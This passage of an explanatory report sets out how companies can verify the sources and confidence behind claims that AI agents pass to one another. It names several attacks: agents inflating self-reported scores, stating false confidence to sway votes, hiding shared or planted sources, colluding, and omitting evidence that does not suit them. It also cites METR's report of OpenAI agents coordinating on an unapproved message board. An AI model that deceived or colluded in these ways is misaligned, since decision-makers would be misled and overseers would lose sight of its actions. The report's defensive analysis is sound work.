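Choosing agents by reported quality sent every task to an agent that had inflated its score, while random choice did so only 25% of the time. Always taking the highest claim causes the harm, because one agent that exaggerates enough can then get all the work, however many good agents are available.

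Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that inflated their scores and the size of the inflation. Self-reported scores did worse than chance in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30% of the agents inflated their scores by a medium or large amount. In the other 26, an exaggerated score could still be better than no information.

A small test with Claude models weakly supports the same conclusion. The weakest of three versions had the highest self-reported quality and received all ten tasks. Its work averaged 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 when the model was chosen at random. Choosing the best model also gave 9.30, so selecting by accurate scores did no better than random selection in this test.

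Prakash proposes labeling every quality score with its origin. A score can be self-claimed, observed by the system during earlier work, attested by a trusted third party or measured by an outside benchmark. The company can then ignore self-claimed scores or give them less weight. Each score should cover one skill and be renewed when the provider changes the model.

The 0.95 in the simulation is an upper limit, because the simulation used the true scores as the attested scores. Real assessors make mistakes, and their scores are only as good as their tests. Prakash did not build a system for issuing or checking attested scores.

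### What a valid record leaves open

PCM moves trust from the agent to the signer. Anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge log records, grants and messages that pass the receiver's checks. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) acknowledges the same limit in a system for sealing records of agent runs, where a keyholder can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Outside witnesses who countersign the log can expose a signer that rewrites old entries, but they cannot tell whether an entry was true when the signer first wrote it.

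A copy held by an independent party is a stronger safeguard. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched their own log exactly. Such a copy is especially useful to a receiver at another company, because the sender's company may run the signer.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) avoids relying on the sender's company by having the service that the agent calls sign a receipt. The receipt includes hashes of the request and the response. In the supplier example, the newspaper's server would sign for the article it sent. But the newspaper has no reason to offer receipts today, and a dishonest service could sign a false one. PCM is easier to adopt because it needs no cooperation from the newspaper.

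The sender also chooses which records to show. Suppose the research agent fetched two independent articles, one with a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of default and the other equally strong against it. A decider that starts at even odds and sees both articles should keep its probability of default at 0.50. If the agent shows only the article that points to default, the decider reaches 0.70, even though every record it saw was genuine.

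Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a general version of this limit. Suppose an agent could have broken a rule without changing any record an auditor sees. The records then fit both an agent that always followed the rule and one that broke it, so no method of reading them can confirm that the agent always followed it. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only recorded information.

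Zhao illustrates this with a made-up firm that says a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three such emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so its status is undecidable. One confirmed email without approval would disprove the firm's claim, but confirming it requires an independent record of every email. Similarly, if all the research agent's web traffic had to pass through a gateway, the decider could ask for the full list of pages the agent opened.

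A record that a message was sent doesn't prove that it arrived. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) requires a receipt signed by the receiver before its software will support a claim that a message arrived.

### An attested message about the supplier

An attested version of the research agent's message would separate the fetching of the article from the inference the agent drew from it:

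```
Claim:        The supplier will fail to pay at least one debt on time
              between 1 December 2026 and 31 March 2027.
Root 1:       newspaper article, 30 November 2026, code 7F3A
  Fetched:    1 December 2026, 09:14, from the newspaper's website
  Logged by:  company gateway
  Text:       hash matches the attached copy
  Verdict:    proven
Inference:    the missed payment makes a default likely
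  Logged by:  research agent
  Verdict:    unproven
Confidence:   0.70, research agent
```

This goes slightly beyond the current version of PCM, whose web claim shows only that the agent reached the newspaper's site. To prove which text the site returned, the gateway must also record the article's hash, as the service does in Figuera's receipts.

The proof removes one doubt, that the agent never had the article. Suppose that in one case out of ten the agent finds nothing and reports a likely default anyway. For an article that is right 70% of the time, the report's likelihood ratio is then (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1), or about 1.97:

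| How often the source is right | Ratio with the fetch proven | Ratio with only the agent's word |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.33 | 1.97 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.1 |

Starting from even odds, proof that the claim came from the newspaper article raises the probability of default only from 0.66 to 0.70. For a source that is right 99% of the time, such as a court filing, proof raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99. A company that can't attest everything should therefore start with its most reliable sources, where the possibility of invention lowers the probability most.

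The record cannot show that the article is right. The reporter may have misunderstood the accounts, or someone may have planted the story. In either case, the gateway would log the same fetch and hash. The decider still has to judge the newspaper by its track record and compare the article with other evidence.

A log entry also cannot prove the forecast, because the default has not happened yet. The same is true of most judgements that agents exchange, such as whether a contract is risky or a repair is urgent. A log can still show what the agent predicted and when, so an agent that put the chance of default at 0.70 on 1 December cannot claim in April that it said 0.95. Once the outcomes of enough logged forecasts are known, an outside registry can calculate the agent's reliability without relying on the agent's own account, provided the log includes every forecast, not only those the agent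 chose to keep.

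## What dishonest and colluding agents can still do

A log can prove that three agents fetched three different articles about the supplier, but it cannot show that one company runs all three agents and wrote the articles. A rival that wants the decider to cancel orders with the supplier could have one agent exaggerate, or set up many agents and websites that seem to confirm one another.

The table compares the four message designs against increasingly strong attacks. It assumes that an outside service assigns the grades and records the handlers, that senders write their own root lists, and that an independent log backs the attested message and stores a hash of each page. "Costlier" means the attack can still work but takes more money, time or risk.

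| Attack | Graded | Chained | Root-listed | Attested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent overstates its confidence | Stops it | Stops it | Fails | Costlier |
| One agent invents a source | Fails | Costlier | Fails | Stops it |
| One agent hides that it copied another | Fails | Costlier | Fails | Costlier |
| One party runs many agents | Fails | Costlier | Fails | Costlier |
| Colluders vouch for one another | Fails | Costlier | Stops it | Stops it |
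| Colluders plant separate-looking sources | Costlier | Costlier | Fails | Fails |
| Agents select only true evidence that suits them | Costlier | Costlier | Fails | Costlier if the full log is open |
| Agents coordinate outside the protocol | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The root-listed message does badly against dishonest agents because the sender writes the list, so it needs to be backed by an outside log. It is still the best design for honest agents whose evidence overlaps.

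### Feigned confidence

Graded and chained messages withstand exaggeration because the decider can ignore the sender's stated confidence and use grades from elsewhere. In a root-listed message, the sender can exaggerate the likelihood ratio instead. For example, it can claim that the article had a 0.99 probability of appearing if the supplier will default and a 0.01 probability if not. The ratio is then 99 instead of 2.33, and a decider who starts at even odds moves to a probability of 0.99. The decider can prevent this by calculating the ratio from the newspaper's record.

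An attested log preserves an agent's exaggerated confidence, so an outside registry can score it later. For claims that come true 70% of the time, stating 0.70 gives an average squared error of 0.21, and stating 0.95 gives about 0.27. The difference shows up only over many claims, and scoring won't deter an agent whose owner is willing to ruin its record for one valuable lie.

When a vote is decided by stated confidence, one agent that falsely reports high confidence can change the result. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose such a scheme, CP-WBFT, in their AAAI paper *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*. Each agent answers a question and gives its confidence, then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The answer with the highest average confidence wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. In one of the paper's examples, six agents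 give the wrong answer, 18, with a confidence of 0.005, and one gives the right answer, 6, with 0.656, so the group chooses 6.

The researchers tested groups of seven agents, six of which they called "malicious". These six were only weaker models, and nobody had told them to fake their confidence. When all seven could read one another and stated their confidence in words and numbers, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on ten maths problems, and from 26% to 30% on ten safety questions. With a version that read confidence from the models' internal states, accuracy reached 100% on both. The researchers had picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong.

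A real attacker would state a confidence of 1.0. If six honest agents put 0.9 on "no default" and one attacker puts 1.0 on "default", the attacker's answer has the highest average and wins. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, ran this attack on groups of seven. The table shows the accuracy of the strongest honest agents before and after they exchanged answers, in groups where everyone could read everyone:

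| Test | Attackers | Before and after CP-WBFT | Before and after receivers' own scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 1 | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 1 | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| AIME 2025 maths competition | 1 | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT 2025 maths competition | 3 | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

The honest agents in the last row ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a strong model offers no protection if the voting rule makes it defer to whichever agent sounds most confident.

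The last column shows the remedy that Lee and colleagues propose. Each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives and ignores the senders' scores. It discards up to three of the answers that it rates below its own and revises its answer using the rest. This worked well on problems whose answers a model can check by working through them, but a receiver has much less to check in a forecast that a supplier will default. They also warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers. They tested only one kind of attack, in groups of seven or nine agents.

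### False ancestry and many agents

An attested message stops an agent from citing an article it never fetched, because the log has no record of the fetch. Agents can more easily hide a shared source. One agent can tell another about an article, and the second can fetch a reworded version from a different website, so the log holds two genuine fetches with different hashes. A chained message may reveal the link, but only if the agents communicated through the protocol, where the delivery software records their messages.

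Bara points out in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that if a system gives independent evidence more weight, an agent benefits from concealing where its evidence came from, and a group of agents can try to fabricate separate original sources. Designing a system in which nobody gains by misreporting a source remains an open problem.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence. An agent can register itself repeatedly, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains, or take control of other agents and have them act on its behalf. The extra identities can create a false consensus or inflate one another's reputations.

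In the supplier example, the rival runs three agents that have all read the same newspaper article. Each declares a different root with a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The decider multiplies the three ratios and reaches 0.927, although the one article supports only 0.70.

If the decider knows that one company owns all three agents, it can count them as a single source, which brings the probability back to 0.70. However, the same rule would reduce a correct 0.927 to 0.70 if the company's agents had honestly examined three separate sources. The rule also assumes that at least one root is real. If the rival's agents invented everything, the correct probability is the decider's starting 0.50, so 0.70 is still too high.

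### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Computer engineers were studying dishonest participants long before AI agents existed. In a Byzantine fault, a component may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different receivers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals around a city who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors.

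In the Byzantine generals problem, a group that can send only unsigned messages needs at least 3f + 1 generals to cope with f traitors, so three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying.

With four generals, the commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each passes on what he received to the other two. Every lieutenant then takes the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each honest one still has two copies of the real order. If the commander sends three different orders, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and make the same choice. Unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, because a traitor can no longer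 alter an order while passing it on.

The method guarantees that all honest members use the same value and that, if the sender is honest, this is the value it sent. It doesn't guarantee that the value is true. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty input device supplies meaningless data, their solution only ensures that every processor uses the same meaningless data. Likewise, if an honest agent reads a forged article about the supplier and passes on what it says, the other honest agents will all use the same forged information.

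"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also argues that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is bad. This is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for predicting whether the supplier will default, because one answer is wrong however evenly the agents are split.

The 3f + 1 rule also assumes that an attacker can't add members. A group of ten can cope with three dishonest agents. If their owner registers seven more, ten of the seventeen members are dishonest, and a group needs at least 31 members to cope with ten.

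AI agents often fail to reach agreement even when it is possible in theory. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, ran hundreds of simulations in which agents had to settle on a number and had no reason to prefer one over another. The agents did not agree reliably even without an attacker. Larger groups and groups with a few dishonest members did worse. Most failures were stalls and timeouts, and few involved an attacker subtly changing the result. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also found failures in groups well within the 3f + 1 limit. Adding a classical filter that discards extreme values before each agent updates restored agreement when every agent could reach every other. A company that needs agreement should therefore leave the voting to ordinary software.

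### Vouching, and paying for agreement

Colluders can also endorse one another's claims. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models an attack in which two compromised agents in a group of six make matching false claims. In a graded message, such an endorsement can earn the information a 1, for "confirmed by other sources". It has no effect in a root-listed message, because an endorsement has no root of its own, and an attested message marks it as one agent's word. In a chained message, it carries some weight, but less than in a graded one. If the registry bases its grades on audited claims, colluders must do honest work before their support counts, but they can do that work on low-stakes claims and then lie about a high-stakes one.

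Vouching becomes more attractive when a system rewards agreement. When nobody can check an agent's report, peer prediction sets the agent's reward by comparing the report with another agent's. The idea is that two agents who examine the same question honestly will agree more often than they would by chance.

Suppose half of all suppliers default and two agents are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A simple scheme pays one dollar per match. A better scheme subtracts the rate at which the agents' answers match on unrelated questions, so that it pays only for agreement that carries information. The average payments are:

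| What the two agents do | One dollar per match | Match rate beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Each reports what it found | $0.58 | $0.08 |
| Both always say "default" | $1.00 | $0 |
| Both report the same secret coin toss | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The better scheme stops agents from giving one answer to everything, but it gives colluders who answer by a shared coin flip over six times the reward of honest agents. Copying has the same effect. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* warns that a scheme that rewards correlated reports can't distinguish correlation that comes from the truth from correlation that comes from one report being based on the other.

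Economists and computer scientists have known about this weakness for years. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes that workers who always give the same answer still earn high payments under traditional schemes. Its own scheme sets the payment to zero when it detects this pattern. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which no agent gains by being the only one to abandon an agreed, uninformative answer, but the agreement pays nothing to anyone except the first participant.

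Other forms of collusion are harder to remove. For example, agents could agree to swap the labels, so that everyone says "default" when they mean "no default" and vice versa. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of schemes designed without prior knowledge of how likely each answer is, honesty can't pay strictly more than every such swap. Anyone who knows about the swap can still recover the honest reports, but the decider would take each report to mean its opposite.

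The effect of collusion also depends on when agents coordinate. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) considers groups in which everyone can collude. If they coordinate before seeing any evidence, honesty can still be among the best-paid stable outcomes, but if they coordinate afterward, no payment scheme can make honesty strictly the best choice. AI agents can exchange their findings in seconds, so a company should expect them to coordinate after seeing the evidence.

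Peer prediction may fail to make people more truthful even without collusion. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an online experiment in which people answered truthfully more often for a fixed payment than for peer-prediction payments. The supplier claim doesn't need peer prediction, because everyone will know by 31 March whether it was true, and the decider can pay for accuracy then.

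### Planted sources and selected truths

Marketers and propagandists sometimes place a story in an obscure outlet in the hope that larger ones will repeat it. A supplier's rival can mislead AI agents in a similar way by publishing false reports about the supplier on three websites. Honest agents then find the reports, list three original sources and attest that they fetched each one. These attestations are accurate, but they don't show that the reports are true or that they came from independent publishers.

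The older designs do slightly better because they grade the source. A new website has no record, so it gets an F in the Admiralty system and no grade in a chained message. If the decider gives each unknown site a likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 7/3, the three sites raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.57. The rival then has to build up a site's reputation first, or persuade an established newspaper to repeat the story.

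A dishonest agent may not need false sources, because it can leave out genuine records that don't suit it, and reading more gives it more to choose from. Suppose such an agent reads ten independent articles about a sound supplier, each right 70% of the time. On average, three of them will wrongly point to a default. If the agent passes on only those three, the decider will put the probability of default at 0.927, compared with about 0.03 if it had seen all ten.

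A grader who already knows about the other articles can give the claim a low number. If no grader knows about them, the decider needs either to see the agent's full log or to choose the sources itself before the agent starts.

Selectively chosen evidence can mislead even when none of it states the false claim. Hu, He and colleagues tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They started with 1,090 false or unverified Twitter rumours about six news events. For each rumour, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini picked true details about the event and arranged them as a series of posts under different names. The posts could suggest the rumour but not state it as fact.

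During the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney, one rumour put the number of hostages at 13. The posts mentioned people visible through the windows and later a count of 13, but they didn't establish that everyone counted was a hostage. The reading agent still concluded, with a confidence of 0.88, that there were 13 hostages.

Fourteen models read each set of posts five times. They first wrote their own conclusions without seeing the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time, and the average was 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open ones. The arrangement seems to have mattered, since the full procedure achieved 77.0% for the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, compared with 26.8% for a single agent working from one prompt. The full procedure also used more model calls, which may explain part of that gap.

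Adding more readers didn't solve the problem. With a vote across five readings, the groups of models still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours. When another model reviewed the posts together with the five reports, they accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. All five reports relied on the same posts, so their agreement added little evidence. The rates may be lower for today's strongest models, since the test used older or smaller ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

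Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. If the posts strongly promote a claim but none establishes it, the monitor warns the reader, who may then answer "uncertain". The monitor flagged 91.1% of the misleading sets and 4.4% of ordinary sets of posts from the same events. In a test with 158 rumours and 80 true claims, the warning and the option to answer "uncertain" together raised the accuracy of four models by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. In a version with fictional names, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

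Those gains are less impressive than they sound, because most of the claims were rumours and rejecting every claim would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% in the version with fictional names, where they did best. In 61% of the sets built around true claims, the monitor found no post that established the claim, so it may raise many false alarms about conclusions that depend on combining several facts.

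A message could make the weak step easier to see. In a root-listed message, the sender would have to give a likelihood ratio for each post, and an attested message would mark the link between "13 people" and "13 hostages" as an unproven inference. Nobody has tested whether this would change the readers' conclusions.

### Coordination outside the protocol

None of the four designs records messages that agents exchange outside the protocol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated on a shared message board nobody had approved. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, all in supposedly separate environments. A log without messages between two agents is therefore weak evidence that they worked independently.

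The decider can allow for this by giving collusion a probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that one party controls all the agents it asked and would make them say "default" whatever the truth. For three agreeing reports, the likelihood ratio is then:

(0.9 × 0.7³ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3³ + 0.1) = 3.29

This gives a probability of 0.767 instead of 0.927. With more agents, the gap widens:

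| Agents asked, all answering "default" | Probability if certainly independent | Probability with a 10% chance of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.56 |

After three reports, each further agreement lowers the probability of default. Ten independent agents that are each right 70% of the time would rarely all agree, so agreement among all ten is evidence of collusion. The 10% chance of collusion is an assumption, and a company would need to set it from its own experience. But any chance above zero limits how much a decider can learn by asking more agents of the same kind.

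### Defences outside the message

A fresh observation by a randomly chosen agent is useful because the colluders can't know whom to corrupt. Suppose the decider puts the probability of a default at 0.767 after three agreeing reports, then asks an independent agent that is right 70% of the time to examine new evidence. If that agent finds no sign of a default, the probability falls to 0.585. If it agrees with the others, the probability rises to 0.885. A decider that had trusted the three reports completely would only drop from 0.927 to 0.845 after the contrary finding.

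The new agent should use a different kind of source, because another web search may return the same planted pages, while asking the lender could expose them.

Random choice also fails if one party can add many agents to the pool. If three of 30 agents belong to the rival, there is a 10% chance that one of them is chosen. If the rival registers 300 more, the chance rises to 92%. The decider can prevent this by drawing an owner at random and then one of that owner's agents. If the other 27 agents all have different owners, the rival's chance is one in 28, however many agents it adds.

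Limits per owner are more effective than limits per agent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, gives each new identity only a small minimum weight. To gain more, an agent must make contributions that pass review or earn the trust of already trusted agents. But creating an agent costs almost nothing, and the paper acknowledges that enough new agents could outweigh established members. If a new agent has a hundredth of an established agent's weight, 101 new agents can outvote it. The paper also recommends measures such as limiting the rate of registrations.

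Counting by owner avoids this but requires someone to find out who the owners are. A rival can hide behind several companies, and checks on legal identity would make that slower and more expensive but not impossible. Honest owners also lose corroboration, although the decider could restore some of it by counting an owner's sources separately when services outside the owner's control attest them, such as a court that signs its own filings. If one owner's agents bring the newspaper article, the court filing and the lender's statement from the earlier example, counting only the strongest gives 0.75, while counting all three gives 0.933.

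Owners may not want to reveal their sources. Bara suggests in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that cryptographic proofs could show that two lists share no root without disclosing either list. Such a proof would cover only the roots the agents listed, so it couldn't expose a shared source that both had left out.

Penalties can make false ancestry unprofitable if the expected loss exceeds the gain. Suppose a false root is worth $10,000 to the rival, which keeps the money even if someone exposes the lie. If audits catch one false root in ten, the penalty must exceed $100,000. The rival will abandon an agent that owes this much, so the penalty has to fall on the owner or come out of a deposit paid in advance.

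Honest agents also make mistakes about ancestry, for example when a newspaper doesn't credit the news agency it copied. A fair rule would punish a sender only when its declaration contradicts the log, and never for writing "unknown". Otherwise honest agents might leave out useful sources to avoid being punished for describing them wrongly.

Monitoring software can also search the pattern of messages for signs of manipulation. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) represents a discussion as a network of agents and replies. It learns to reconstruct this network and, before the next round, removes the agent that fits the reconstruction worst. This can remove a lone saboteur without changing the messages or the models. It is riskier against a coordinated group, because if most agents repeat the same lie, the one that fits worst may be the honest agent that checked with the lender.

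## Withdrawing a bad source and testing the protocol

Suppose the newspaper retracts its article about the supplier on 10 December. By then, agents have used the article in forecasts, summaries and purchasing decisions, some of which no longer mention it. Defense HUMINT's burn notice on a fabricator failed because nothing connected the notice to his report. A protocol has to connect the retraction to everything based on the article, while keeping any conclusion that has enough other support.

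### Truth maintenance

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a solution he called a truth maintenance system. It works alongside a program that draws inferences and records the reasons for each inference as a justification. A claim is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. A claim that is "out" lacks support but may still be true.

The supplier example gives a small graph with three pieces of evidence: the newspaper article, a court filing and the supplier's sales figures.

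| Claim | Recorded support | Article withdrawn | Filing withdrawn too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supplier missed a payment in November | The article, or the filing | Stands | Falls |
| 2. The lender has refused new credit | The article | Falls | Falls |
| 3. A default is likely | Claim 1 with the sales figures | Stands | Falls |
| 4. The December parts will be late | Claim 2 | Falls | Falls |
| 5. Summary: "Supplier in trouble, expect late parts" | None recorded | Stays by mistake | Stays by mistake |

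When the article is withdrawn, the system checks the claims that cite it. The filing still supports claim 1, so the system keeps claims 1 and 3. Claim 2 has no other source, so the system withdraws it and claim 4, which depends on it. The summary drew on claims 3 and 4, but nobody recorded the links, so the system never checks it.

Doyle's system requires every chain of support to end in something that needs no further support, so two claims that cite only each other cannot keep each other "in". The same rule stops two agents from supporting a claim just by repeating it to each other.

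*An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that stores the same information by listing, with each claim, the smallest sets of starting assumptions that would establish it. Claim 3 would have two sets, {article, sales figures} and {filing, sales figures}. To withdraw the article, the system ignores every set that contains it, and a claim stands if any of its sets remain. The decider can also check what would follow if the filing were false too, without changing any records. But the number of sets can grow quickly, since 20 pieces of evidence have about a million combinations. Doyle's version takes less computation if the decider needs only one current view.

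Both systems treat support as all or nothing, whereas a forecast can lose part of its support. In the earlier example, the article, the filing and the lender's statement together gave a probability of 0.933. Without the article, the odds fall from 14:1 to 6:1 and the probability to 0.857. A company should then reconsider if its threshold for cancelling orders is 0.90, but not if it is 0.80. The article's ratio returns to 1, not below it. If the newspaper retracted the article because the lender confirmed the payment, that confirmation is new evidence and needs its own root.

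Ordinary software should do this work, because language models tend to abandon conclusions that the remaining evidence still supports. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. The models always answered correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models switched correctly 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, they kept the right answer only 46.7% of the time. This rose to 74.5% when the models wrote a short explanation before answering. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across four sets of problems.

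### What happens when links are missing

Several recent systems apply dependency records to the memory of AI agents. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes everything derived from a bad item out of use at once, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence. Six existing memory systems without this step left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use, while *MEMOREPAIR* left none when the dependency records were complete.

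Rebuilding recovered much less than withdrawal removed. On one of the two benchmarks, the method restored between 22% and 45% of the items it tried to repair, and even attempting every possible repair restored at most 49%. The company then has to collect the missing information again or do without it.

The result also depends on nearly perfect records. Zhao and colleagues deleted a small share of the links at random and measured how many affected items stayed in use:

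| Links lost | Affected items still in use | Expected for a chain of 19 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The last column, added here for comparison, gives the chance that at least one of 19 links in a row is missing, which is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ for a loss rate of p. The close match doesn't prove that the real chains were this long, but it shows how a small loss rate can have a large effect, because one missing link hides everything beyond it.

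Links to sources disappear most often in summaries. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that when a summary drops its sources, the system can't trace a withdrawn source to it. If the links survive, the system can retire the summary and rebuild it from the remaining records, as *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) does. Agents should treat a summary without links as having an unknown origin and should not use it to support an important decision.

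Missing links can also make a sound claim fall. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that the sources a writer attaches to a memory may leave out evidence that supports it. If the agent that wrote claim 1 had listed only the article, withdrawing the article would make the claim fall even though the filing supports it.

Software can avoid some of these gaps by recording everything an agent read before it wrote a claim. But this also links the claim to material that only influenced the agent, like the brochure in the earlier example. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues label such links "candidate", meaning that the content may have contributed to the claim but hasn't been shown to support it. It is reasonable to use all the links to find claims that need checking, but only the support links to decide which claims to withdraw.

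Some current designs skip that second step. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), withdrawing a record revokes every belief derived from it and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. In the supplier graph, this would revoke claims 1 and 3 despite the filing. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It marks as needing verification any claim that the old record supported, and keeps the text of replaced records so that an agent can still answer questions about the past. In the paper's test of 300 questions, removing these verification marks raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could have been chance.

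Dependency records also miss changes that nobody announces as a withdrawal. If a large company buys the supplier, the article is still accurate, but the forecast of a default may no longer follow from it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for such cases when an agent returns to a project. One step lists later events that might undermine a stored item, and another checks each event against the item. With one Qwen model, this method was 52% accurate on a test of unannounced changes, compared with 30% for the best comparison method, and used about 2.3 times as many tokens.

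### What agents should admit to a shared memory

A withdrawal is easier if fewer bad claims get in. Agents that work together often write to a shared memory, where one agent's entry becomes another's starting point. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had teams of six agents work for six rounds with such a memory. A rule decided which of their claims to admit, and another agent then answered a question using the memory alone. These are the results for teams running on Claude Opus 5:

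| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False final answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 44% | 73% |
| Majority of cited sources | 67% | 53% | 41% | 62% |
| A model decides | 47% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Two independent sources | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| Recent authoritative source, no contradiction | 12% | 35% | 6% | 60% |

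The last column covers only cases with a true answer to find. Requiring two independent sources kept out many false claims, but it rejected true ones even more often. Because the rule also recognised copies by their wording, it stopped every word-for-word copy of a false claim but admitted 72% of the reworded ones across the four model families tested.

The authoritative-source rule did best because it relied on a label. When the researchers labelled a reworded false copy as an official register document, the rule let it through, and the final answer was false in 70% of cases. A sender therefore must not write this label itself.

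Li and colleagues also tried a version of the two-source rule that was given an exact record of which reports were copies. It rejected all the copies, but it admitted false claims in 95% of the cases where a second source had independently restated them. It also rejected true claims backed by a single source. Complete root lists would solve the copying problem, but someone would still have to judge whether each root is right.

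Once a false claim was in the memory with nothing to contradict it, the answering agent repeated it in 97% to 99% of cases. When the memory held a true claim alongside a single false one, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases. The system had commands for contesting and replacing entries, but none of the rules withdrew anything, so all 1,695 false claims they admitted stayed in the memory.

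These results favour storing a doubtful claim with its status and roots over simply admitting or rejecting it. The store can then label a claim as single-source and upgrade it when an independent report arrives. Withdrawn claims need stricter treatment. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) removes excluded memories from the model's prompt entirely, instead of relying on a warning label that the model could overlook. An archive can still keep the withdrawn claims for audits.

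The software also has to record which entries each agent read. The agents had instructions to declare any shared claim they relied on, but those running on Qwen3.5-9B declared none for 78 claims in the main scenarios.

### False withdrawals

A supplier that wants to keep its orders can falsely withdraw bad news instead of forging good news. A false notice withdrawing the article lowers the probability of default from 0.933 to 0.857, and a second one withdrawing the court filing lowers it to 0.667. Each notice also affects every other claim that depends on the same root, so a withdrawal needs at least as much proof as the evidence it removes.

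The right to withdraw something should depend on who made it:

| Who sends the notice | What they may withdraw | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher of a root | Its own item | A valid signature, or a retraction on the site where the gateway fetched the item |
| An agent that drew an inference | That inference only | Its signature and the reason |
| The registry | A grade it issued | The audited claims behind the change |
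| Anyone else | Nothing directly, but they may request a review | Evidence that another party can check |

Outsiders need a way to request a review because a forger will not retract a forgery. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not write the Niger documents, but it could point to faults in them that others could verify. A reviewer with no tie to the challenger or the source should then examine the evidence and sign the decision.

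During the review, the decider can calculate the probability both ways, as it does for a report of unknown origin. If the two figures lead to different decisions, it should postpone any action it can't undo, such as cancelling a contract. The review should have a deadline, and each owner should have a limit on open requests, so that a rival can't block decisions by disputing everything.

A withdrawal must also be reversible. In MemTX, a revoked record can never return to use, which is risky because the withdrawal notice could be false. Keeping the old record and adding signed entries for the withdrawal and any later reinstatement is safer. The notice should identify the exact item withdrawn, since a newspaper can correct one paragraph without withdrawing the rest of the article.

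### The test procedure

No benchmark in Wang and colleagues' survey tests the whole chain from source to final decision, so a company has to put together its own test. The six steps below use the supplier claim and start with one article that gives a probability of 0.70.

| Step | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Sends the same report again word for word, reworded, and through another agent, with the same root code | The probability stays at 0.70 |
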